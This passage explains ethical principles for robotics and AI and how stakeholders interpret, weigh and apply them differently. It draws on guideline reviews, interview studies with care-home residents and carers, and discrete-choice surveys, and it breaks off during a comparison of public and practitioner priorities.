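# Defining Ethical Principles for Robotics and AI, and How Stakeholders Interpret Them

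## What the principles are and the three ways people differ over them

An ethical principle for robotics or artificial intelligence (AI) is a short, general statement of something a robot or AI system, or the people behind it, should respect, such as safety, privacy or transparency. Governments, companies, professional bodies and trade unions have published hundreds of lists of such principles, mostly since 2016. The lists look similar, but the groups that wrote them often mean different things by the same words. These differences tend to appear late, when someone has to build a machine that follows a principle or decide whether a machine has violated it.

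### From laws for robots to principles for people

The tradition starts with Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround", where his three laws of robotics first appeared. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, the second requires it to obey human orders, and the third requires it to protect itself. Earlier laws take priority over later ones. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) lists more than twenty later sets of principles by date, many of them direct replies to Asimov. American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed one of the earliest in 2009. Their first law applies to humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other two still apply to the robot, which must respond to people as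 their roles warrant and may protect itself so long as it can hand over control smoothly.

A British group went further the next year. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its arts and humanities counterpart, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science, who drafted five principles. The text went online in 2011 and into a journal six years later, as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, explain. They reject Asimov's laws partly because no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm. Their main objection is that the laws address the wrong party, since the people who design, sell and use robots are the ones who can answer for them. In condensed form, the five principles are:

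1. Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design one solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
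4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Makers should not design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
5. Every robot should have a person with legal responsibility for it.

Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the first three principles correct Asimov's three laws in turn, and that the exception for national security was a compromise. Most of the people present had pacifist wishes, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group feared that the whole document would lose its influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. None of the drafters she had spoken to was entirely happy with the result.

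The group's fourteen members broadly agreed, but they also wrote each principle twice, in semi-legal language and in plainer words for the public, and the two versions do not always match. The semi-legal third principle concerns the design process, whereas the plain one is that robots should be safe and secure. If a robot breaks somebody's wrist, a manufacturer with flawless test records has arguably met the first wording but not the second.

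International bodies then published their own sets of principles. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which has seven headings. A month later the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, issued its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which has five principles and was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has four values and ten principles, and all 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Neither the OECD nor the UNESCO recommendation is legally binding.

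All three texts include safety, but their wording differs in ways that would matter to an engineer. The OECD says a system should pose no "unreasonable" safety risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse. UNESCO calls for unwanted harms to be prevented and eliminated, without that qualifier. The European experts ask for a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducible behaviour. A robot with a small, known risk of pinching a finger could meet the OECD's principle but violate a literal reading of UNESCO's.

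In a note she added in 2023, Bryson described the OECD's five principles as essentially the British five in a slightly different order, with human well-being in place of the rule on weapons. Her comparison is fair for the headings but less so for the aims behind them. The British drafters wanted transparency so that nobody would mistake a machine for a creature with feelings, while the OECD also wants people to have enough information to challenge a system's output.

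### Eighty-four documents, eleven headings

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far the lists agree. They searched link collections, Google results and reference lists until 23 April 2019 and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. They attached 1,180 tags to passages about ethical principles and sorted the tags under eleven headings. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reuse this scheme in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* and count 63 distinct codes (labels such as "disclosure" or "redress") under the eleven headings.

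No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or the duty to do no harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The others were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

The 60 documents under non-maleficence address different concerns, which the reviewers coded as security, safety, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, and "non-subversion". Security is about attackers, precaution is about how to act when the danger is uncertain, and bodily integrity is about what happens to a particular person's body. A company that wrote only about hackers and a transport ministry that wrote only about crashes would each add one to the 60. Part of the apparent agreement therefore comes from the reviewers'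 choice of headings, which they made with the help of the academic literature on ethics.

The meaning of "harm" varies as much. Jobin and colleagues found that in the documents it mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, and less often loss of skills, loss of trust, or emotional or economic damage. Privacy therefore appears both as a separate principle and as a kind of harm. Depending on the guideline, the same dispute may be a conflict between safety and privacy or fall entirely within the duty not to harm.

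The reviewers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so a guideline available only in Chinese could not appear. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own. Later, larger reviews did not overturn the original findings. A review published by the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and found agreement on generic principles, sharp disagreement over what to do in practice, and again no principle common to all. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) extended the count to 200. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that more than 600 policy papers on AI existed by then, and that organisations share principles but vary significantly in how they interpret and apply them.

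### One fall, three disagreements

The people who might disagree over the principles outnumber those who write guidelines. The OECD defines stakeholders as all organisations and individuals involved in, or affected by, AI systems, directly or indirectly. It calls the subset with an active role in a system's life cycle "AI actors". For a care robot in a private flat, the stakeholders include the manufacturer, the care company, the carers, the person who lives there, her family, the regulator, whoever investigates an accident, and a neighbour who walks past the camera. UNESCO explicitly counts end-users as AI actors and assigns ethical responsibility to actors according to their role, so under its wording the resident may carry some responsibility. Few people in her position have helped write the lists of principles. Companies and government agencies together issued 37 of the 84 documents that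 Jobin and colleagues collected, and a federation of unions issued one.

Suppose the resident is an 81-year-old woman who lives alone. Her robot has a camera, can recognise a person lying on the floor, and can send pictures to a monitoring centre. One night it detects a fall in the bathroom, asks aloud whether she is all right, gets no reply for twenty seconds, and sends the pictures.

People can differ over the *meaning* of the principle. The manufacturer's engineer calls the robot safe because it has never struck or pinched anyone. The resident's daughter calls it safe if help arrives quickly after a fall. A security specialist at the care company will not call it safe until she knows that no outsider can access the camera. Each holds a different conception of safety, meaning one of several readings the word allows, so they could agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about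 whether it is safe.

Mother and daughter might instead share a conception of the principles and differ over *weight*, or how much each values one principle relative to the others. Both accept that safety means prompt help and that privacy means no pictures leave the flat without permission. The daughter still wants a camera in the bathroom, while the mother would rather accept the risk of going without one. Boden and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a care robot gathers information around the clock and transmits it to a hospital. They hold that the benefit must be balanced against the person's privacy and her right to control her own life, including her right to refuse treatment. They do not specify how much privacy should be given up for faster help. UNESCO acknowledges that its principles may conflict and calls for a "contextual assessment" guided by proportionality and human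 rights. This gives the two women a way to discuss the camera but leaves the decision to them.

The mother and daughter may also agree on all of that but differ over *application*. They have settled that pictures may leave the flat only when there is good reason to think the mother is hurt. She had knelt down to look for a dropped pill and did not feel like talking to the robot. The daughter thinks twenty seconds of silence from someone on a bathroom floor is good reason, but the mother points out that she ignores the robot most evenings. They disagree only about whether this case was a breach. A review of guidelines is unlikely to reveal a disagreement like that, because guidelines seldom include judgments about particular cases.

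The three kinds of dispute have different remedies. A shared definition can settle a dispute over meaning but not one over weight, where somebody has to find out which trade-offs people would accept and then decide whose preference prevails. Disputes over application call for better facts, such as how often she fails to answer, or a sharper threshold.

People often mistake one kind of disagreement for another. The mother might say that a machine that films her in the bathroom is not safe. Her view fits the many guidelines that treat loss of privacy as a harm. She may hold a broader conception of safety, or she may be giving privacy more weight and phrasing that as a claim about what "safe" means. One way to tell is to avoid the word and ask both women only about injuries, minutes until help arrives, and who sees the pictures. If their disagreement disappears, it was about the word's meaning.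 If the mother agrees that the camera would bring help sooner but still wants it gone, it was about weight.

### From principle to indicator

To get from a word like "safety" to something an inspector can check takes several steps, and the usual name for the whole job is operationalisation. Someone picks a conception of the principle. From the conception they derive requirements, statements specific enough that a given robot either meets them or does not. For each requirement they then need an indicator, an observable fact that serves as evidence. Here are two conceptions of safety followed down the chain for the care robot, with invented figures:

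| Step | Safety as not injuring anyone | Safety as help in time |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The robot should be safe | The robot should be safe |
| Conception | The robot's own movements hurt nobody | A person who falls gets help before the delay harms her |
| Requirement | The arm stops within 2 cm of first contact with a person | A human operator learns of a fall within 60 seconds in at least 95 of 100 staged falls |
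| Indicator | Stopping distances measured on a test rig | Time stamps from the staged falls |

The two columns match only in the top row. A robot that never moves or calls anyone would fully satisfy the left-hand column but fail the right.

Part of the principle can also be lost at each step. If the staged falls use young volunteers dropping onto mats, accurate time stamps may look excellent even though the robot misses an old woman sliding slowly down a wall and so doesn't meet the principle.

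Published texts cover the chain unevenly. The High-Level Expert Group on AI calls its seven headings "requirements", but they belong nearer the top of the chain because no robot could simply pass or fail "technical robustness and safety". In July 2020 the group went further down the chain with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist that developers fill in about their own systems. The group had revised it after a pilot with a survey and interviews. Across the wider set of guidelines, Jobin and colleagues found that principles did not fully correspond to actionable requirements and that several principles had no real characterisation.

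The three kinds of disagreement arise at different places on this chain. People who disagree about meaning share a principle but hold different conceptions of it. People who disagree about application differ at the bottom of the chain, over whether a particular night's events met a requirement. A disagreement about weight involves two chains. The one for privacy ends in a requirement to keep the bathroom camera off, and the one for safety seems to need it on, though the requirement in the table is only that an operator learns of the fall within a minute. A pressure-sensitive floor mat that sends no pictures might meet that requirement, and then mother and daughter could both have what they want without either changing her mind about whether privacy or safety matters more.

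## Asking people what a principle means to them

The mother and daughter could work out what each meant by "safe" because they were only two people and could talk. A company that wants to put the same robot in several thousand flats has to learn the different things people mean by the word before it builds anything, and most people have never spelled out what they mean. Researchers find out mostly through interviews and group discussions, and the answers they get depend heavily on how they ask.

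### Asking about the word or about a case

The most direct way to learn what a principle means to people is to name it and ask them for a definition. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) showed AI experts a list of five values with the request "Please define each value based on your cultural context." Such a question gets answers about the word itself, in the speaker's own terms. But the phrase "based on your cultural context" hints that the interviewer hopes for a definition tied to the expert's culture. An expert who had learned her idea of privacy from an American textbook, and was happy with it, would have to resist that hint to say so.

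Schlicht and Räker (2023), in *A context-specific analysis of ethical principles relevant for AI-assisted decision-making*, described everyday nursing situations to nurses and care-home residents in Germany and asked whether the nurse had decided rightly, and why. They withheld their own definitions of the principles to avoid steering anyone's reasoning. This can make it hard for a researcher to decide which principle an answer belongs to. If a resident replies that the nurse should have talked to the man for longer, that could be about his autonomy or about kindness.

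Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, combined the two approaches to study a robot that would fetch residents of a Swiss nursing home and walk them to therapy. For each of the robot's six tasks, the interviewers first asked an open question about what mattered, then asked people to pick three of 14 cards, each of which named and defined a value. The trust card described a firm conviction that a person or thing is reliable and dependable. One resident who pointed to it explained that whatever he told the robot would stay confidential. A robot that reliably reported every conversation to the nurses would fit the card's definition but violate his trust. People evidently can understand a value differently from the definition they are given, and the interviewers learned this only because they asked for reasons as well as choices.

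Asking people about a concrete case works better than asking them about a word when they have little experience of the technology, or when nobody would admit to opposing the principle. For *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues (2026) interviewed 116 older people, family carers and professional carers in Switzerland. They used pictures and a video of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, so that everybody would have the same machine in mind. This was sensible, because one older participant counted a stairlift and an adjustable bed as robots.

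In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers' judgements depended on the type of robot. They associated dignity with robots that help people move or get into bed, but also saw new physical dangers in them. For robots that monitor vital signs or deliver supplies, they talked more about human oversight. Asking what dignity means for "care robots" in general would have obscured these differences.

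Cases can also bring out disagreements that people wouldn't guess from the definitions. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues asked care workers about a robot that films the bathroom to detect falls, nearly the same problem as in the mother and daughter case. Medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and about respecting a request to stop filming, while caregivers saw watching as part of their duty. The two groups came to similar decisions in another case, about someone who ignores the robot's reminders to take medicine, so that case alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

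Cases have drawbacks too. People may judge the product instead of the principle, as many of Wangmo and colleagues' participants did when they called the very old "too old" for Pepper. They may also leave out concerns the case doesn't bring to mind. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people and professional caregivers connected privacy with visual technologies that made them feel observed, but did not bring it up for robots. Since robots can also carry cameras, this omission is poor evidence that participants wouldn't mind being observed by one, and an interviewer has to ask about it directly.

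### Turning answers into conceptions

Researchers code interview transcripts by attaching short labels to passages, merging labels that seem alike and grouping the rest into themes. Zhong and Schmiedel began with 315 labels and merged them into 104. For instance, they combined getting to the therapy room without accidents and guiding the resident there safely into one label, protecting the resident from danger on the way. The merger is reasonable, but an engineer who saw only the final label couldn't tell whether the speaker wanted an arm to hold or clear directions.

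Some researchers start coding with a list of principles, and others build the list as they read. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, searched their transcripts for six values from a framework they had published earlier, while also looking for new themes. Zhong and Schmiedel added a value whenever nothing on their list fitted, and ended up with 22, eight of which had not appeared on the cards. A fixed list makes studies easier to compare, but researchers who use one will tend to find what is on it. Schlicht and Räker wrote their scenarios to raise beneficence (doing good to others), respect for autonomy, and justice, so their report that participants' reasoning clearly reflected these principles is weak evidence that nurses think in such terms unprompted. Participants' disagreements about each principle are more informative, because the researchers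 had not told them what the principles meant.

Using a second coder makes the results depend less on one person's reading of a transcript. A colleague of Zhong and Schmiedel's independently assigned values to all 315 initial labels, and the team discussed the differences. In Oguine and colleagues' study, four authors read every transcript, one drafted the labels and two others refined them. Such discussion can improve the coding, but readers can't tell from it how often the coders disagreed beforehand.

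### Fourteen experts and five values

Oguine and colleagues looked for people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. They identified 62, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an online interview of 45 to 60 minutes. The article lists three experts for Bangladesh, two each for New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each for Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica. Most of the experts were academics or other researchers. The study's five values were bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy.

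Participants described privacy as something families and communities hold collectively. One explained that in Māori culture "we talk about us, rather than I", and complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. On this view, a decision to share data involves the family's reputation and well-being, and it depends more on knowing and trusting the recipient than on a consent form.

Participants linked *transparency* to trust, and to being able to question a decision and trace where it came from. One described farmers who ask how an AI tool knows it is going to rain, and who become uneasy about sharing their data because nobody can explain. Publishing all of a company's technical documentation might not make it transparent to them.

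Participants took *fairness* to mean access to a system, representation in its data and a say in its design. "You can't call it fair if people cannot even access it," one said. Oguine and colleagues contrast this with parity in outcomes. For example, a crop-advice service that is equally accurate for all its users would be fair in terms of outcomes, but not in terms of access if half the farms in the district had no signal.

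The remaining answers varied more. Participants attributed *bias* to data that does not represent their communities, but most also associated it with treating Western standards as universal, which one of them compared to colonial practice. For *explainability*, they wanted explanations in local languages, with references from everyday life. A participant from New Zealand also complained that a system gives confident answers that users can check only if they already know the answer, a problem that is not specific to New Zealand. Participants also said the list lacked values such as respect, community and collective well-being.

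Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for the difference between what a framework's drafters meant and how people interpret it locally. They interviewed experts about the frameworks but did not interview the drafters, so they took the intended meanings from published texts and other scholars' criticism. The gap may be narrower than they suggest, at least for transparency, since the OECD also wants people to be able to challenge a system's output.

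The interviews offer little evidence for collective privacy. Both supporting quotations come from one participant, whom the article lists as an academic in Bangladesh, although one quotation describes Māori families. Either the listing is wrong or the participant was describing someone else's culture. Oguine and colleagues also cite Indigenous scholars who have developed related ideas, so this interpretation of privacy does not depend on the interview alone.

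### Autonomy and justice in German nursing homes

Schlicht and Räker interviewed 15 nurses and 15 care recipients between October 2021 and May 2022, and dropped two of the recipients' interviews because the answers were too hard to understand. Everyone considered three situations, both with and without an AI system supporting the nurse's decision. In two of them, about bodily care and social contact, a nurse must either follow a resident's stated wish or carry out a care task against it. In the third, short staffing forces a nurse to choose between emotional support for one person and routine care for many.

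Participants mostly agreed that beneficence meant preventing physical harm, meeting basic needs and promoting emotional well-being, and that it required nurses to notice what somebody needs and adapt to the situation.

They disagreed about what autonomy means. Many held an individual conception, in which the resident decides and the nurse provides information without interfering. Others held a relational conception, in which people make choices within relationships, and a person with dementia can keep some autonomy through shared decisions and a preserved sense of identity. Suppose a man with mild dementia refuses a wash. A nurse with the individual conception checks whether he is competent to decide and, if he is, leaves him alone. A nurse with the relational conception also watches his face, asks colleagues what they know about him, and may conclude that he is afraid of the bathroom.

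People also disagreed about justice. Several said it forbids discrimination based on religion or skin colour. Some wanted scarce time shared equally among residents, while others wanted it to follow need. This difference affects how they would judge the same software. One nurse expected a system "fed by data" to recommend helping the larger number of people, regardless of how any individual felt. Another expected it to be more objective than a nurse and to go by what people need. Both could be right, depending on which needs the designers record.

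The article does not report these splits by group, so they can't show whether nurses and residents disagreed with each other. All the quotations illustrating the three principles in its main text come from nurses. The study included only residents without cognitive or communicative impairments. There are good reasons for that, including informed consent, but it left out the people whose autonomy is hardest to define.

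### Residents, carers and suppliers of care robots

Zhong and Schmiedel's Swiss nursing-home study shows more clearly who held which view. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. All the groups feared that a resident would fall on the way to therapy, so they would not have considered a robot safe merely because it avoided hitting anyone. One therapist wanted something residents could lean on when they felt dizzy. Residents wanted the robot to adjust its speed, give a signal and overtake them on the left.

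Residents and some of their relatives understood "respect" differently. Residents associated it with recognising their rights and accepting their decisions. Two relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority, or residents might not follow it. If a resident declined therapy, a robot designed around the residents' view would accept her refusal, while one designed around the relatives' view might reasonably press her a little. Residents also disagreed with each other about privacy. One was content for the robot to knock and come in, but another insisted that it wait for permission.

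Draper and Sorell had found similar differences among 123 older people, family carers and paid carers, in 21 discussion groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. In one of the study's four stories, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and refuses to let his robot alert his daughters-in-law. All the groups agreed that old age alone is no reason to take choices away from people. The older participants tended to think that Louis's wish should prevail if no compromise worked. Family carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were less willing to give in, and one described the alerts as "the bare minimum" for continuing to support him at home. In *Misalignments of values and preferences*, professional carers likewise felt obliged to keep people safe where older people might prefer independence and a natural course of ageing. The groups seem to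 differ more in how much weight they give to safety and independence than in what they take those principles to mean.

Some of the disagreement in Draper and Sorell's groups came from different ideas of the robot's role. People who saw it as a servant expected it to obey, while those who saw it as an extension of the nurse thought it shouldn't help Louis gamble online, just as a visiting nurse wouldn't suggest a game of poker. Two people who understand autonomy the same way can therefore still disagree about the robot, unless the interviewer makes its role clear.

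Neither study included developers, but for *Ethics and Accountability of Care Robots*, Rajamäki and Helin interviewed the head of a Finnish robotics company in 2022, along with a lawyer, a practical nurse, an older person's relative and an IT consultant. The relative wanted care providers to tell patients and families who is accountable for what. The consultant cared less about publishing algorithms than about identifying the factors behind a decision. The company head noted that companies usually keep their algorithms and training data confidential, and suggested that a public body maintain a dataset for checking how systems behave. A robot could pass such a check even if its maker explained nothing to families.

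Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes a larger comparison from Japan, in which Akuta and colleagues analysed replies from 1,122 potential users, including older people, families and care staff, and from 83 robot developers. The developers' main concerns were safety and privacy. About 80% of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with healthcare professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share them with robotics companies. For many users, privacy seems to depend on who receives the data, and a developer who thinks of privacy as keeping hackers out could miss that. However, the survey measured willingness to share data, not what either group meant by "privacy".

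### How far a few interviews reach

The interview studies mostly used purposive samples, which means that the researchers chose people for who they were or what they knew, often from among those who were easy to reach. This method suits a search for the different ways people interpret a principle. Even one resident who thinks that trust includes confidentiality shows that the interpretation exists, and a designer can then allow for it. Finding out how common an interpretation is, or how people rank the principles, requires a survey. Draper and Sorell decline to quantify their participants' views or generalise from them.

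Small groups can also miss an interpretation altogether. Suppose one resident in five holds a particular conception of safety. If researchers picked five residents at random, the chance that none of them held it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 14 residents, the chance falls to about 4%. This calculation doesn't apply to purposive samples, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. For example, experts with a grievance against global frameworks may have been keener to talk to Oguine and colleagues than those who found the frameworks adequate.

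Claims about countries need even more evidence. Seven of the ten countries in that study had a single expert, so readers can't tell a Jamaican interpretation from that of one humanities scholar who works on Jamaica. The three experts listed for Bangladesh all research how people interact with computers or AI, so they are a poor cross-section of the country. Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that their participants do not represent whole cultures, but their abstract presents the interpretations as fitting "local moral logics". To support that claim, they would need several people from each country and evidence that answers differ more between countries than within them. They would also need to ask the farmers themselves, because the study reports their unease about the rain forecasts only second-hand.

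Rajamäki and Helin draw a much stronger conclusion from less evidence. Based on five interviews, they conclude that the ethical problems in earlier academic work on care robots are not relevant to practical healthcare. A supplier and a nurse can explain why a problem seems remote from their work, but they can't establish that it will not arise.

### One shared value or several

Someone who believes in universal principles could accept all these findings. Schlicht and Räker took their principles from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who distinguish a common morality of abstract norms, such as telling the truth, from particular moralities that make those norms specific. A rule that researchers must obtain written consent belongs to a particular morality, so two hospitals can use different consent forms without disagreeing about honesty. Similarly, an extended family that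 shares one phone needs different privacy rules from a woman who lives alone, though all of them may want control over who learns what about them. Oguine and colleagues write that their participants "did not reject these values" but gave them several meanings depending on context, which a universalist would call different applications of the same values.

This reply can become impossible to refute if the shared value is stated too vaguely. "Treat information about people properly" fits every conception of privacy but gives an engineer no guidance. Before the interviews start, a universalist should have to state the shared value precisely enough to decide some cases.

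People in Dhaka and Basel who define privacy differently may be picturing different households, phones and laws. To test this, an interviewer could describe the same household to both in detail. If their judgments about it agree, they were probably applying the same value to different circumstances when they defined privacy. If their judgments still differ, and so do their reasons, they more likely hold different conceptions of privacy.

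The interviewer needs a case where the different conceptions lead to different answers, and many natural examples don't provide one. All three relatives in the Swiss study disliked the robot having information about the resident's family. Zhong and Schmiedel interpret this as concern for the relatives' own privacy, but someone who thinks privacy belongs to the family as a whole would object just as much. A more telling case would be a family in which every adult has individually agreed to share the robot's recordings, but the elders, who decide for the family as a whole, have refused on its behalf. Sharing the recordings would breach privacy if privacy belongs to the family, but not if it belongs only to individuals. The interviewer should ask whether there is a breach separately from whether the sharing should go ahead, because a person may see a breach but think it worth accepting, which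 reflects how much weight they give privacy rather than what they take it to mean.

None of these studies included such a test. The transparency answers seem to apply a shared value, since a farmer in France would presumably also want an explanation he could follow. Fairness as access is harder to classify, because people with reliable connections may never have had to consider whether a service that others can't reach is fair. Collective privacy is the most likely to reflect a different conception, but nationality may not reliably predict who holds it. Some nurses and residents in Germany understood autonomy as relational, so an interviewer who looked for that view only outside Europe would have missed it.

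## Measuring which principles each group puts first

Even if the mother and daughter mean the same thing by privacy, an interview gives only a rough idea of how much delay in getting help each would accept to protect it. The care company also can't learn from it how several thousand other families would make the same trade-off. Researchers use surveys for this, and the order of priorities they find depends a good deal on how they ask the question.

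### Rating, ranking and choosing

The simplest survey asks people to rate the importance of each principle separately, usually on a five-point scale. Ratings are easy to give and show how much someone cares about each principle in absolute terms, but respondents can call every principle extremely important. Ratings can also hide preferences that matter when people have to choose. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), factual accuracy ranked only tenth of 20 principles when participants rated them individually, but it was an important factor when people chose between two whole sets of principles for AI systems.

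Ranking forces people to put one principle above another but doesn't record how much more they value it, so someone who values safety slightly more than privacy looks the same as someone who would give up all privacy for a little more safety. A looser version asks people to pick a fixed number of principles from a list. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) had software developers pick five of eight, because people tend to rate every principle as important. Percentages from such a survey need comparing with chance. Random picks of five from eight would include each principle 62.5% of the time, so a principle that 60% of people pick is chosen slightly less often than chance.

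Rating values and picking the most important ones can even give opposite results for the same people. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which AI practitioners picked fairness among their top five values more often than the American public did, but rated its importance in concrete situations slightly lower. Practitioners rated most of the values lower than the public did, so fairness could still rank higher relative to the other values despite its lower rating. Whether a company concludes that practitioners care more or less about fairness than the public would therefore depend on which measure it used.

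The third method shows people whole systems and asks which one they would choose. The mother might choose between a robot that sends pictures and brings help in one minute, and one that sends no pictures and takes four minutes. The researcher infers how important privacy is to her from many such choices, rather than asking her directly. This method comes closest to measuring "weight", since every choice involves giving something up.

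### Inside a discrete choice experiment

The usual form of this method is the discrete choice experiment, which came out of econometrics and marketing research. It has four steps:

1. The researchers list the features they want to compare and describe each in words that respondents can follow.
2. They construct imaginary systems with different combinations of these features, often at random.
3. Each respondent sees a series of small sets, typically pairs, and picks one system from each.
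4. The researchers fit a statistical model to all the choices, which gives every feature a coefficient.

The model assumes that a system's value to a person has two parts. One is the sum of the coefficients of its features, written V. The other is random and stands for everything the researchers can't observe, including mood and inattention. The person takes whichever system has the higher total. Under a standard assumption about how the random part varies, the probability of choosing system a is

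P(a) = exp(V_a) / Σ exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the systems on offer, including a itself. This is the logit formula, and fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose two care robots are identical except that the first keeps all its pictures inside the flat, a feature with a coefficient of 0.4. Everything they share cancels out, so V can be set to 0.4 for the first robot and 0 for the second. Since exp(0.4) is about 1.49 and exp(0) is 1, the first robot gets 1.49 / (1.49 + 1), or about 60% of choices. If the second robot had some other feature worth 0.3, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and the first robot's share to about 52%.

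Coefficients have no natural unit, which makes them hard to compare between groups. People who click carelessly or don't understand the descriptions choose more randomly, which pulls all their coefficients towards zero. Their results then look the same as those of people who understood the descriptions but had weak preferences.

### Four countries, three settings and eleven principles

Carroll and colleagues used this method on the 11 headings from Jobin and colleagues' review of guidelines. They had 829 participants: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined one of three situations: medical diagnosis and treatment with AI assistance, a bank's AI assessing their loan application, or a course taught by AI. With that situation in mind, they made 11 choices between two systems, each showing four principles drawn at random. An icon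 and three short lines explained each principle. The lines for privacy listed respect for users' privacy, privacy rights as a core design principle, and secure data.

The table gives the coefficient for all participants together, then how far each country lay above or below it. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences, and the last column lists the significant shifts by setting.

| Principle | Overall | US | Germany | China | Australia | Shifts by setting |
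|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | +0.027 | −0.008 | −0.153* | +0.135* | |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | +0.051 | +0.042 | −0.083* | −0.010 | Financial +0.114, educational −0.073 |
| Transparency | 0.155 | −0.015 | +0.023 | −0.061 | +0.053 | Educational −0.057 |
| Trust | 0.150 | +0.104* | −0.002 | −0.080* | −0.022 | |
| Non-maleficence | 0.144 | −0.071 | +0.031 | −0.157* | +0.196* | Medical +0.150, financial −0.093, educational −0.057 |
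| Responsibility | 0.124 | −0.010 | +0.024 | −0.073* | +0.059 | |
| Dignity | 0.077 | −0.006 | −0.011 | −0.033 | +0.051 | |
| Beneficence | 0.076 | −0.003 | −0.031 | −0.043 | +0.077 | |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.049 | +0.067 | −0.033 | −0.075* | +0.041 | |
| Sustainability | 0.016 | −0.006 | −0.030 | +0.021 | +0.014 | |
| Solidarity | 0 | +0.028 | −0.011 | +0.020 | −0.038 | |

Solidarity's overall coefficient of zero is a baseline and doesn't mean that people saw no value in it. Every system displayed exactly four principles, so the model can only estimate the effect of replacing one principle with another. Under the coding Carroll and colleagues describe, a system offering privacy would get about 56% of choices against an otherwise equal system offering solidarity, and 51% against one offering fairness. The coefficients for fairness, transparency, trust and non-maleficence are so close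 that their order could easily change in another sample.

The setting changed the order in ways that make sense. Patients put avoiding harm first, and loan applicants put fairness first.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Chinese participants had lower coefficients for nine of the eleven principles, which could mean their choices were noisier. They were also recruited through a different survey platform and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans. But noise alone would shrink all the coefficients in proportion, so it wouldn't explain why privacy fell from first place to below fairness and transparency in China. Some of the difference in priorities is therefore probably real, but the experiment can't separate the effect of culture from those of age and recruitment.

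Individuals differed far more than countries did. Carroll and colleagues also ran a latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by the pattern of their choices alone and estimates separate coefficients for each group. A model with four groups fitted the data best. The last column below shows the logit formula applied to each group's strongest preference, with solidarity as the alternative.

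| Group | Share of participants | Strongest preference | Resulting share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility (0.10) | 52% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness (0.59) | 64% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy (1.57) | 83% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence (2.08) | 89% |

The moderates valued every principle above solidarity. The largest group showed a significant preference only for responsibility, described in the experiment as developers accepting legal liability for malfunctions and having a policy that supports whistle-blowers. Chinese participants and those in the educational setting were more likely to belong to this group. Participants' attitudes to AI and self-assessed knowledge of it did not predict their group.

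Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group implicitly trusts institutions to supervise AI, and they take this as support for regulation, certification and formal liability. A coefficient of 0.10 is weak evidence for that interpretation. The experiment did not measure trust in regulators, and its attention check came at the start, so it could not detect people who lost interest later. Some of the 47% in this group may have deferred to institutions, but others may have been answering without paying attention or have had preferences that didn't fit any of the other three groups.

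### The public, practitioners and developers

People's jobs might matter as much as their country, since those who build a system settle many trade-offs before any user sees it. Jakesch and colleagues compared three US groups: a sample matched to the census (516 people after attention checks), crowdworkers, who are paid online for small tasks such as labelling data (607), and AI practitioners (140). Each person picked five of 12 values, so random picking would select each value 42% of the time. The public picked safety most often, at 76%, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers largely agreed with the public, though they picked accountability less often. Practitioners were less likely to pick safety and performance, and more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity.

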